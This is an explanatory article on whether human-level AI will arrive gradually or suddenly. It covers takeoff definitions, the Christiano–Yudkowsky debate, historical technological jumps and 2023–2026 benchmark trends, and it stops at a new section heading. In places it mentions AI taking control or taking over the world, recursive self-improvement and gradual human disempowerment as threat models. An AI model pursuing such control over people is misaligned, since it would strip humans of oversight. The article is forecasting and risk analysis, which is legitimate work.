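# Gradual or Sudden Arrival of Human-Level Machine Intelligence, and Whether Humans Could Co-exist with It

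## What human-level machine intelligence means, and three questions about its arrival

Human-level machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly every cognitive task at least as well as a typical skilled human. Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about how machines might reach human level, how soon they would surpass it, and what would happen to the people living alongside them.

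The first of these three separate questions is about the path, whether AI reaches human level in stages, each system somewhat more able than the last, or in a jump. The second is about the calendar time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, an interval that could be a week or a century. The third is about co-existence, whether humans and AI systems could live in one society over generations. Co-existence could mean parity, a period in which the two have roughly equal abilities overall. It could also mean human control over more capable machines, a body of law that binds both, or human dependence on systems that people no longer direct. Some writers fear gradual disempowerment, a slide into that last condition in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any seizure of power.

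People and AI can be equals only for as long as AI stays near human level. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an introduction for general readers, describes a slow transition in which people work with AI as equals for fifty years. Even if AI reaches human level gradually, it may not stay there that long.

### Where authors set the bar

Definitions of "human level" differ a good deal. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to switch to AI and could finish the engineering within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, including how a plumber makes sense of what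 he sees. A collection of narrow systems that together met this standard would count as AGI.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, set a lower bar, which is that machines can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The expert surveys they discuss use a higher one, which requires machines to outperform humans at every task. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for that milestone was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires firms to adopt the machines as well as laboratories to build them, was 2116, though a newspaper might well use the same name for both milestones. A year earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164. Even when the definition stays the same, changing the wording of the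 question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people in the same organisation, using the same data and terms, reach very different conclusions.

Setting a low bar for human-level intelligence makes its arrival earlier and so lengthens the interval after it. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, makes this point about people who expect AGI within a year or two. They disproportionately have a milder version of AGI in mind, so they appear to expect a longer interval after it than they would under a stricter definition.

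The threshold for superintelligence is no more precise than the one for human-level intelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything minds do, including wisdom, social skill and creative work in science. He did not specify how much smarter it must be, and his definition leaves open what the intellect runs on. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which do things no individual can do but perform far worse than a person at others. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

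### Turing, Good and Vinge

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI does the research that improves AI. Recursive self-improvement is a narrower term for AI systems developing their own successors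 with little or no human work. Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone. Applying it to the interval between human-level and ultraintelligent machines requires a further premise, that machines merely as good as human researchers would already start the process. Even with that premise, the argument doesn't establish how AI would reach the level of human researchers.

In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

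### Continuous is not the same as slow

Progress is continuous when capability follows its earlier trend and discontinuous when it jumps many years ahead of that trend. Takeoff is the passage through the interval, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long it lasts. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, notes that many people use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, and suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise.

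*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps the disputes about AI risk, separates the ideas more strictly. It defines a discontinuity as a very large, very sudden jump in AI capability around human level that isn't caused by AI speeding up its own improvement. It calls acceleration from AI doing AI research an intelligence explosion, and either can happen without the other. A discontinuity can take AI up to human level, or from human level to well beyond it.

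In the four imagined histories below, AI always reaches human level in 2040.

| | Slow: an interval of decades | Fast: an interval of a year or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | Each year's systems handle a few more kinds of work. In 2040 they match skilled people, about when the charts had pointed. Further gains become harder to find, and superintelligence comes in 2085. | The charts point to 2040 here too. But AI has taken over more of AI research every year, so the curve has been steepening all along, and superintelligence comes in the spring of 2041. |
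| **Discontinuous** | AI stays useful but limited until one laboratory finds a missing method. Its next model matches professionals at everything, twenty years ahead of the trend. The model is costly to run and hard to improve, and superintelligence comes in 2085. | The laboratory makes the same leap. Its model runs cheaply on chips that already exist and improves its own training, and superintelligence comes within a month. |

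The history that is both continuous and fast causes most of the confusion. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. Cotra and Piper give a reason to take this history seriously in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. A laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over, and if those AIs did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. People in such a world would see the change coming and, as CeSIA points out, could try their safety measures on weaker systems first, but they would not get a generation of parity with machines.

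### Three ways to time a takeoff

The best-known definition of takeoff comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, he measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Takeoff includes a point he calls the crossover, after which AI itself supplies most of the input to further progress.

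In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff based on economic statistics. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes him as saying that takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At roughly the recent pace of 3% a year, it takes more than twenty years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be an economic upheaval that the world as a whole has never seen.

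Davidson instead measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. Automation in this sense requires both a capable system and enough compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI, to replace everyone now doing the task. He estimates that AI at the starting point would be worth about $10 trillion a year, because world output is around $100 trillion, about half of that pays for human labour, and AI would do a fifth of the labour. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving could account for 5%, and by 50% the transformation might already be under way. His period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins because he thinks the bigger dispute is about the years before human level.

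The same history can therefore count as slow by one definition and fast by another. Suppose weaker AI spreads through the economy and world output doubles between 2034 and 2038. In January 2039 a laboratory builds a human-level system, and four days later it has a superintelligent one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling came first, but fast by Bostrom's, because superintelligence followed human-level AI within days. If AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2032 and all of them in January 2039, the takeoff lasted about seven years by Davidson's measure.

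Gradual AI development can also count as a fast takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI that develops gradually but makes up so little of the economy that it barely affects world output until just before it becomes transformative. Output then leaps without first doubling over four years. A commenter on that post answered with a calculation that adds AI output to human output, holds human output at one unit, and triples AI output every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output also equals one unit, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so the total has just gone from slightly over one to two. Ordinary human growth would cover the small shortfall, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows fourfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is half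 a unit, and total output has grown by only about 50% in the previous four years. This takeoff counts as fast under the same test, even though the curve is just as smooth.

Output is an imperfect measure because it depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability from the laboratory into firms, institutions and daily life. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which concerns how quickly AI improves, from impact takeoff, which concerns how quickly its effects on the world grow. Planned Obsolescence proposes another measure, based on physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft: how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the world makes in one calendar year.

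### What gradualists and their opponents agree on

Christiano's 2018 essay argues that people disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, and much less about what happens afterward. He expects weaker systems to change the world drastically before it arrives. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay passage by passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden and fatal arrival, replied that he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. The two disagree sharply about the decade before superintelligence, but neither expects a long plateau at human level. Yudkowsky did object to the claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He thinks people who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect the large impact to be further from the present, because beliefs about intelligence also affect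 when one expects superintelligence to come within reach.

That agreement covers only these two camps. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes four positions. Yudkowsky expects both a jump and an intelligence explosion, and Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, although he foresees an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Sceptics also expect neither, but think the economy will take years or longer to double. Planned Obsolescence suggests that many sceptics may think AI scientists would speed research up modestly, or only keep it from stagnating. For them the interval could be very long, or never end.

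### How researchers measure progress

Two measures carry much of the evidence about the path. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, that take people anything from seconds to many hours, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. AI systems then attempt the same tasks repeatedly. Their success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline. In simplified form the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

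p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon. With β equal to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish in minutes, and it may fail at a ten-minute task unlike any in the test set. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, there are too few failures to fit the curve accurately.

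The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with scored answers. A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of history, because early models all score near zero and a few years later strong models all score near the maximum. Epoch therefore fits one statistical model to all the results, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the scores. Each AI model gets a number for capability, and each benchmark gets one number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with capability. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different papers. An old model and a new one with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if a middling model shares a benchmark with each.

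The zero point of that scale is set by convention, so scores can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios. For example, a model at 150 is not 20% more capable than one at 125. The index also has no mark for human level, so a steady line on it can be evidence of a continuous path, but it doesn't show how far along that path human level lies.

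## Why human-level AI may arrive in stages

The best-known argument for a continuous path comes from Christiano's 2018 essay and depends more on economics than on any theory of intelligence. A slightly worse version of a valuable system is usually easier to build and worth nearly as much. If many people are trying to build the system, one of them will finish the slightly worse version first and put it to use. Superintelligent AI would be extremely valuable, so before anyone builds it, somebody should have built less capable but still very powerful AI, which should already have changed the world.

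Christiano makes the same point about investment. Suppose a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could probably have spent half that sum to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Some investor would have funded that earlier AI, because it would have brought its owners six months of enormous profits.

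The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the defender of the gradualist view, but adds that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Testing the premises

The premise that a worse version is easier to build is hard to deny. People are evidence for it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that if an ideal AI would be much smarter than a human, humans are working examples of a lesser general intelligence. But the premise doesn't establish how much earlier the worse version arrives. Yudkowsky objects that a prototype built two hours before the finished system would satisfy it. Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling of world output before any one-year doubling requires a gap of years, so he also has to assume something about the pace of development.

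Competition is supposed to make progress gradual. When many well-funded teams want the same thing, they adopt each improvement as soon as it becomes feasible, so no large one is left for a rival to find. The Astral Codex Ten post illustrates the exception with a company that designs brilliant products but has never had a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions of units. The jump is possible only because nobody at the company had been trying to sell anything.

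AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, was far stronger than earlier Go programs. Christiano attributes this jump to neglect, arguing that too few people had cared about the problem to fill in the steps between. He expects far fewer such leaps once investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. However, almost any jump can be blamed on neglect after the fact by defining the field narrowly enough. Computer Go, for example, was a small field only when considered separately from the rest of computer game-playing. Christiano's forecast is more useful than his explanation, because investment on that scale has since arrived, and large leaps in the abilities that AI companies most want to sell would now count against him.

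The premise that the worse version is worth nearly as much is the most doubtful of the three. Some products are useless until they are complete. In 1865 a ship laid more than a thousand miles of telegraph cable across the Atlantic before the cable broke, and the unfinished line carried no messages between the continents. AI Impacts gives the example of half a word processor. If general intelligence is like this, AI developers could make steady technical progress for years but produce little of value until the last component is in place.

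Research work, at least, doesn't seem to have so sharp a threshold. In some laboratories, interns do most of the work and need the professor only for the hardest problems. An AI that could do the interns' work would already be useful. As it improved, each discovery would take fewer hours of human labour, and the last step from very few hours to none would make little difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents this as a reply Christiano might give. The argument is plausible where people can check the AI's work quickly. Where checking takes as long as doing the job, an AI that is right 95% of the time may save no time, and a small gain in reliability could suddenly make it worth using.

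AI Impacts has a more general reply to the idea that AI might start at a high level on some new measure. If the new ability mattered, it would also affect something people already track, such as how well a firm turns resources into profit, and large jumps in such broad measures are rare. A related worry is that once a human-level system exists, its owners could run a vast number of copies the next day. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player. Anyone can copy it onto millions of machines at once, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. This comparison assumes that human-level AI will have close predecessors, so it can't be used to prove that it will have them.

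Christiano's premises don't establish that weaker AI will change the world before superintelligence arrives, because people would have to adopt it first, and regulators, customers and professional bodies may delay that for too long. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Christiano suggests testing the slow-takeoff view by how much AI earns. On that view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, a large share of today's world output, before AI becomes powerful enough to double world output annually. AI companies earn nowhere near that much yet, so the test is still unresolved.

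### Many small innovations, many separate services

Robin Hanson made a related case against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate. He expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gears made steam engines possible, steam engines made railways possible, and the world changed over some decades, with no identifiable day on which industrialisation happened.

Hanson worked as an AI researcher for nine years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes his recollection that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. He found that getting many details right mattered more. He saw learning as hundreds of separate skills, and thought a small team could hardly pull ahead of its rivals in all of them. The futurist Anders Sandberg adds that growing knowledge forces people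 to specialise, so a small group lacks experts in most of the areas it needs and would no longer be small if it hired them. Hanson also says rival teams copy, buy and trade one another's advances, so a lead in one area seldom turns into a lead in everything.

Some parts of this argument have held up better than others. Hanson thought the first human-level machines would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. His view of architecture has also held up poorly, since nearly all leading language models descend from the transformer, a single neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But the transformer also shows how even a very important innovation can spread beyond its inventors. Google's rivals could read the paper, and OpenAI had trained its first GPT model using the design by the following year. Hanson's argument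 is weaker for any future idea that a laboratory keeps secret.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, described another way AI could become general without a jump. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI development produces services, which are systems that each carry out a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third check those circuits for faults. AI research also consists of such tasks, including preparing data, proposing designs and running tests. As services take over more of these tasks, AI speeds up its own development without any one system rewriting itself.

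Drexler attributes general capability to the whole collection of AI services, because some of those services develop new ones. If a hospital needs something that no existing system does, the collection can produce a system that does it. The list of human tasks without a matching service would get shorter until little was left on it, so nobody could point to the first human-level machine. This need not take long, since automated research could shorten the list faster every year.

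Language models have departed from Drexler's picture. Developers found that one large model trained on a very broad range of text could translate, write code and answer medical questions, so they did not have to build a separate system for each task. When such a model improves, every product that depends on it can improve in the same week. Drexler's description fits the products better than the models. A coding assistant, for example, may combine several copies of a general model, each working on a separate assignment, with a search tool and a program that runs tests.

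### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

Christiano and Hanson both appeal to the way technology usually develops. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) tried to find out how often technology instead advances in sudden jumps. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. In their worked example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

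They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. Because many historical records are sparse or erratic, they also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the energy of particle accelerators. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all of these large, robust jumps: an Egyptian pyramid, an enormous steamship, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, a German long-range gun, the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a new kind of superconductor. Nuclear weapons made the largest jump of the modern era,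 putting the energy released per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives.

Transatlantic flight shows how such a jump can come from gradual progress. For about eighty years, passenger liners had set the speed record for crossing the ocean, each a little faster than the last. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years, aeroplanes gained speed and range without affecting the Atlantic record. In 1919 the British airmen Alcock and Brown crossed in a converted bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.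 By AI Impacts' measure of how quickly a military load could cross the ocean, they were 351 years ahead of the trend.

The record for airspeed itself had no comparable leap. Its only jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976 was one of 19 years, in 1956. Whether progress looks continuous can therefore depend on the measure chosen. Sudden jumps can also sometimes be predicted. Grace says of intercontinental missiles that someone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted what would happen once rockets had the range.

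The pattern of jumps gives some support to Christiano's point about effort. Sixteen of the trends concerned product features that are desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The German gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Large jumps were easier where few people had a reason to compete. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, since governments cared a great deal about explosives.

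Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries in its competition. But that competition had existed for only two years, so there was little earlier trend to compare it with.

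### What the base rate can and cannot show

AI Impacts treats its results, including the 32% figure, as a loose upper bound because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The figure also can't be read as the chance that AI will jump to human level, since a trend may have jumped only once in several centuries, while a sudden arrival of human-level AI requires a jump at one particular point. On average, the trends had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. That rate may be too low for a modern technology, because it includes long stretches of ancient history with few records, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

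Given the base rate, anyone who expects a jump needs a reason to think AI will be unusual. AI Impacts examined the proposed reasons and found none convincing, though its review leaves the question open.

The sample of past technologies can't settle which of them AI most resembles. A large jump in AI's overall usefulness is unlikely if AI is like shipbuilding, but much easier to imagine if it is like nuclear fission. Grace lists several features that may explain why nuclear weapons arrived so suddenly: a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a huge and abrupt investment, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material. AI certainly has the investment. The two sides disagree about whether general intelligence has anything like a critical mass, and counting old inventions won't resolve that. Also, no technology in the sample did research on itself or designed a better version of itself.

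### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons now provide a record of AI's own progress. The index scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), except the last two, which come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

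| Model | Date | ECI score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | – | at least 16 hours |
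| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year compared with about 8 before. During an acceleration like this, each new model is still only a little better than the one before it. A jump occurs when one model scores far above the trend, after which progress may well continue at the old rate. Grace found that 15 of the 38 historical trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and 14 of those 15 had a jump at the same time. The 2024 acceleration is therefore a good reason to look for a jump.

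AI Impacts' method gives a simple way to look for a sudden jump. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best model thirteen months later should score about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, a few weeks ahead of that trend. Its lead over the slower pre-2024 trend is larger but still modest. Starting from GPT-4, the slower rate would have brought the index to about 154 by September 2026. The actual score is 13 points higher, or a little over a year and a half of progress at the old rate, and that lead built up over several models.

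This is good evidence that progress has been continuous so far, but the test for discontinuity can miss large jumps in AI. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra is about 41 points, or five years of progress at the pre-2024 rate. If one laboratory had closed that gap in a single step, AI Impacts would not have counted it as even a moderate discontinuity, because the threshold is ten years of progress. AI is advancing so quickly that a jump of two or three years could catch everyone unprepared. A combined index can also hide a sudden gain in one ability, and scores on some individual benchmarks have risen sharply within months.

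The time horizons show a similar acceleration. METR's January table gives a doubling time of about 196 days over the full series since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the recent doubling time for METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. At one doubling every 196 days, GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon would have grown to just under 80 minutes by the time GPT-5 came out. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, about nine months ahead of that trend. Models from rivals OpenAI and Anthropic follow one another up the list, as Hanson would have expected.

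The most recent horizons are much less reliable. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit Claude Mythos Preview has already reached. METR could not reliably tell whether that model's true horizon is 20 hours, which would fit the trend well, or 200 hours, which would be a large leap. For models released since the spring of 2026, the evidence that progress is still continuous therefore comes mainly from the Epoch index.

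## Why human-level AI may arrive suddenly

Steady progress so far doesn't rule out a jump later. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until the jump, so past progress can't show which of them is right. Those who expect a jump argue that a threshold lies ahead.

### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence comes from evolution. The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago, which is recent in the history of animals, and their brains still have much the same structure. Yet humans have mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. Only the second increase produced a species that took over the planet. Neural networks can also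 grow in large steps. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as GPT-2. Perhaps most such increases will bring modest gains and one will bring a sudden jump to human-level intelligence.

The same post applies this to the history of AI. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the decades since AI research began in the 1950s, seven million years correspond to about one year. The post says the comparison is very forced, but a one-year gap between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI would leave no time for world output to double over four years.

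Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at designing technology, so easy improvements could go unmade for millions of years. AI companies want useful abilities and will make such improvements as soon as they find them. AI Impacts infers that if evolution had selected for the things humans are good at, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. It also doubts that individual intelligence explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because language lets people build on one another's discoveries. Modern humans existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so much of the difference in what the two species achieved appeared long after their brains diverged.

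Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He accepts that developers who aim for general ability will get a different curve from evolution's, but not that the curve must therefore include a system with most of humans' ability and a tenth of their impact.

Christiano's argument is stronger. The ape-human case is good evidence that a small change in design can transform results that nobody was selecting for, but AI companies are selecting for them. There is also no obvious equivalent in AI of the last quadrupling in neurons. AI Impacts points out that if more hardware alone brought such disproportionate gains, developers would probably have used it already, and they have been enlarging their systems about as fast as they can afford.

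### A missing component

Model size may be a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky expects the first transformative AI to come from somebody discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, whatever the size of the models at the time. He notes that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, and didn't do it by giving a failed one four times the wingspan.

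*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes two ways human-level AI could arrive suddenly. In the first, AI is like a machine that does nothing until someone fits a missing gear, and then runs properly. Whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a person's brain, is probably like this, since a project that was 99% complete would have far less than 99% of the person's abilities. In the second, only a few breakthroughs remain and each is large. If all the remaining breakthroughs are the same size, each covers half the remaining distance to human level when two are left, but only 2% when fifty are left.

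Nobody knows how many breakthroughs human-level AI still needs. The project roughly counts three major paradigms so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps thirty decent-sized breakthroughs. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four conceptual advances still to come: understanding language or common sense, accumulating knowledge, discovering hierarchy, and managing one's own thinking. Language models have since gone a long way towards the first, but they did so over many successive versions rather than in the sudden jump that a single missing piece would have produced.

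AI Impacts objects that large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. Anyone who expects a jump because intelligence is simple therefore has to show that it is unusually simple, even among inventions. Rob Bensinger, who joined Yudkowsky and Christiano in the 2021 discussions, questioned how much past inventions can tell us. He argued that whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that could do science as well as a person without much compute is a fact about the physical world, and doesn't depend on how large innovations usually are. He is right about that, but the history of invention is still relevant to how people would find such an algorithm, and they usually find crude versions first.

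Recent AI history also shows that a new method doesn't have to break the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks on the way to current language models, including neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. It also discusses how new a paradigm would have to be to produce human-level AI. If human-level AI needs another step like the one in 2024, the trend would probably get steeper. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster that year, but no model scored far above the others.

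### Unused compute

A new method could also have a large effect because of the computers that already exist. In what researchers call a hardware overhang, the world already has far more compute than the first human-level AI needs, so the AI's owners can immediately copy it, speed it up or enlarge it.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and each copy of its best AI researcher occupies 100 of them, so it can run 1,000 copies. If someone then finds a method that does the same work on one chip, the laboratory can run 100,000 copies as soon as it installs the new software. It doesn't need idle chips to do this, since it can take them from the old system.

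AI Impacts considers a related argument. Searching for a good design probably takes much more compute than training one system, and training takes much more than running it. By the time researchers have enough compute for the search, they therefore have enough to run a huge number of finished systems. The audio-player comparison applies here too, because the new systems would replace slightly worse ones. Plentiful compute makes a jump in methods much more serious, but it doesn't cause the jump. In the example above, the laboratory's sudden gain came from a hundredfold improvement in efficiency. If that improvement had come in twenty smaller steps, the number of copies would have grown in twenty steps as well.

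### Byrnes's case for a brain-like design

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that human-level AI could arrive suddenly once a missing insight is found, because compute is abundant. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and he takes the human brain as proof. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, which he regards as one more or less uniform learning system, and the instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome. Yet this one design learned to farm, do physics and run companies without modification. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful way of learning is still undiscovered.

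He expects whoever discovers it to need very little else. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute used on the leading language models of 2022. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first version that does anything impressive and superintelligence. He thinks this transition would take at most two years, and perhaps less than a week if one training run passes both points. None of this requires AI to improve itself, though he thinks self-improvement could shorten the period further.

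The most surprising part is the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, which rests on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models imitate enormous amounts of human writing, so they become useful long before they can match people. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It would need nearly all its parts working before it could do anything that language models can't. This is a clever answer to Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version comes first and is worth nearly as much. In Byrnes's scenario, the worse version that comes first is worth almost nothing because language models can already do everything it can.

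He also challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that would let the new systems do impressive work yet keep them from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

A reply to the post suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency. The first working version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain. Somebody with a large data centre would probably train a cruder system that could automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make early versions useful sooner by combining them with language models or training them on human writing. The commenter notes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet reaching today's models took years. Even AlphaZero, by the commenter's estimate, would need about 30 to 300 times more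 compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

Byrnes added a partial answer in July 2026. He argued that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes largely from their dependence on data and compute, so a brain-like system wouldn't need to repeat it. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test while no such system exists.

Byrnes's case also depends on his belief, which he doesn't defend, that language models will never reach superintelligence. He describes existing human knowledge as their natural limit, but their recent results in mathematics make that limit look higher than it did in 2025. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, an early 2026 interview with Shapira, he agreed that coding agents seemed an important development, though he hadn't installed one himself. He thinks the new design is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, so steady progress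 in language models through 2026 doesn't refute him, but it does make them more likely to have changed the world before his scenario can begin.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

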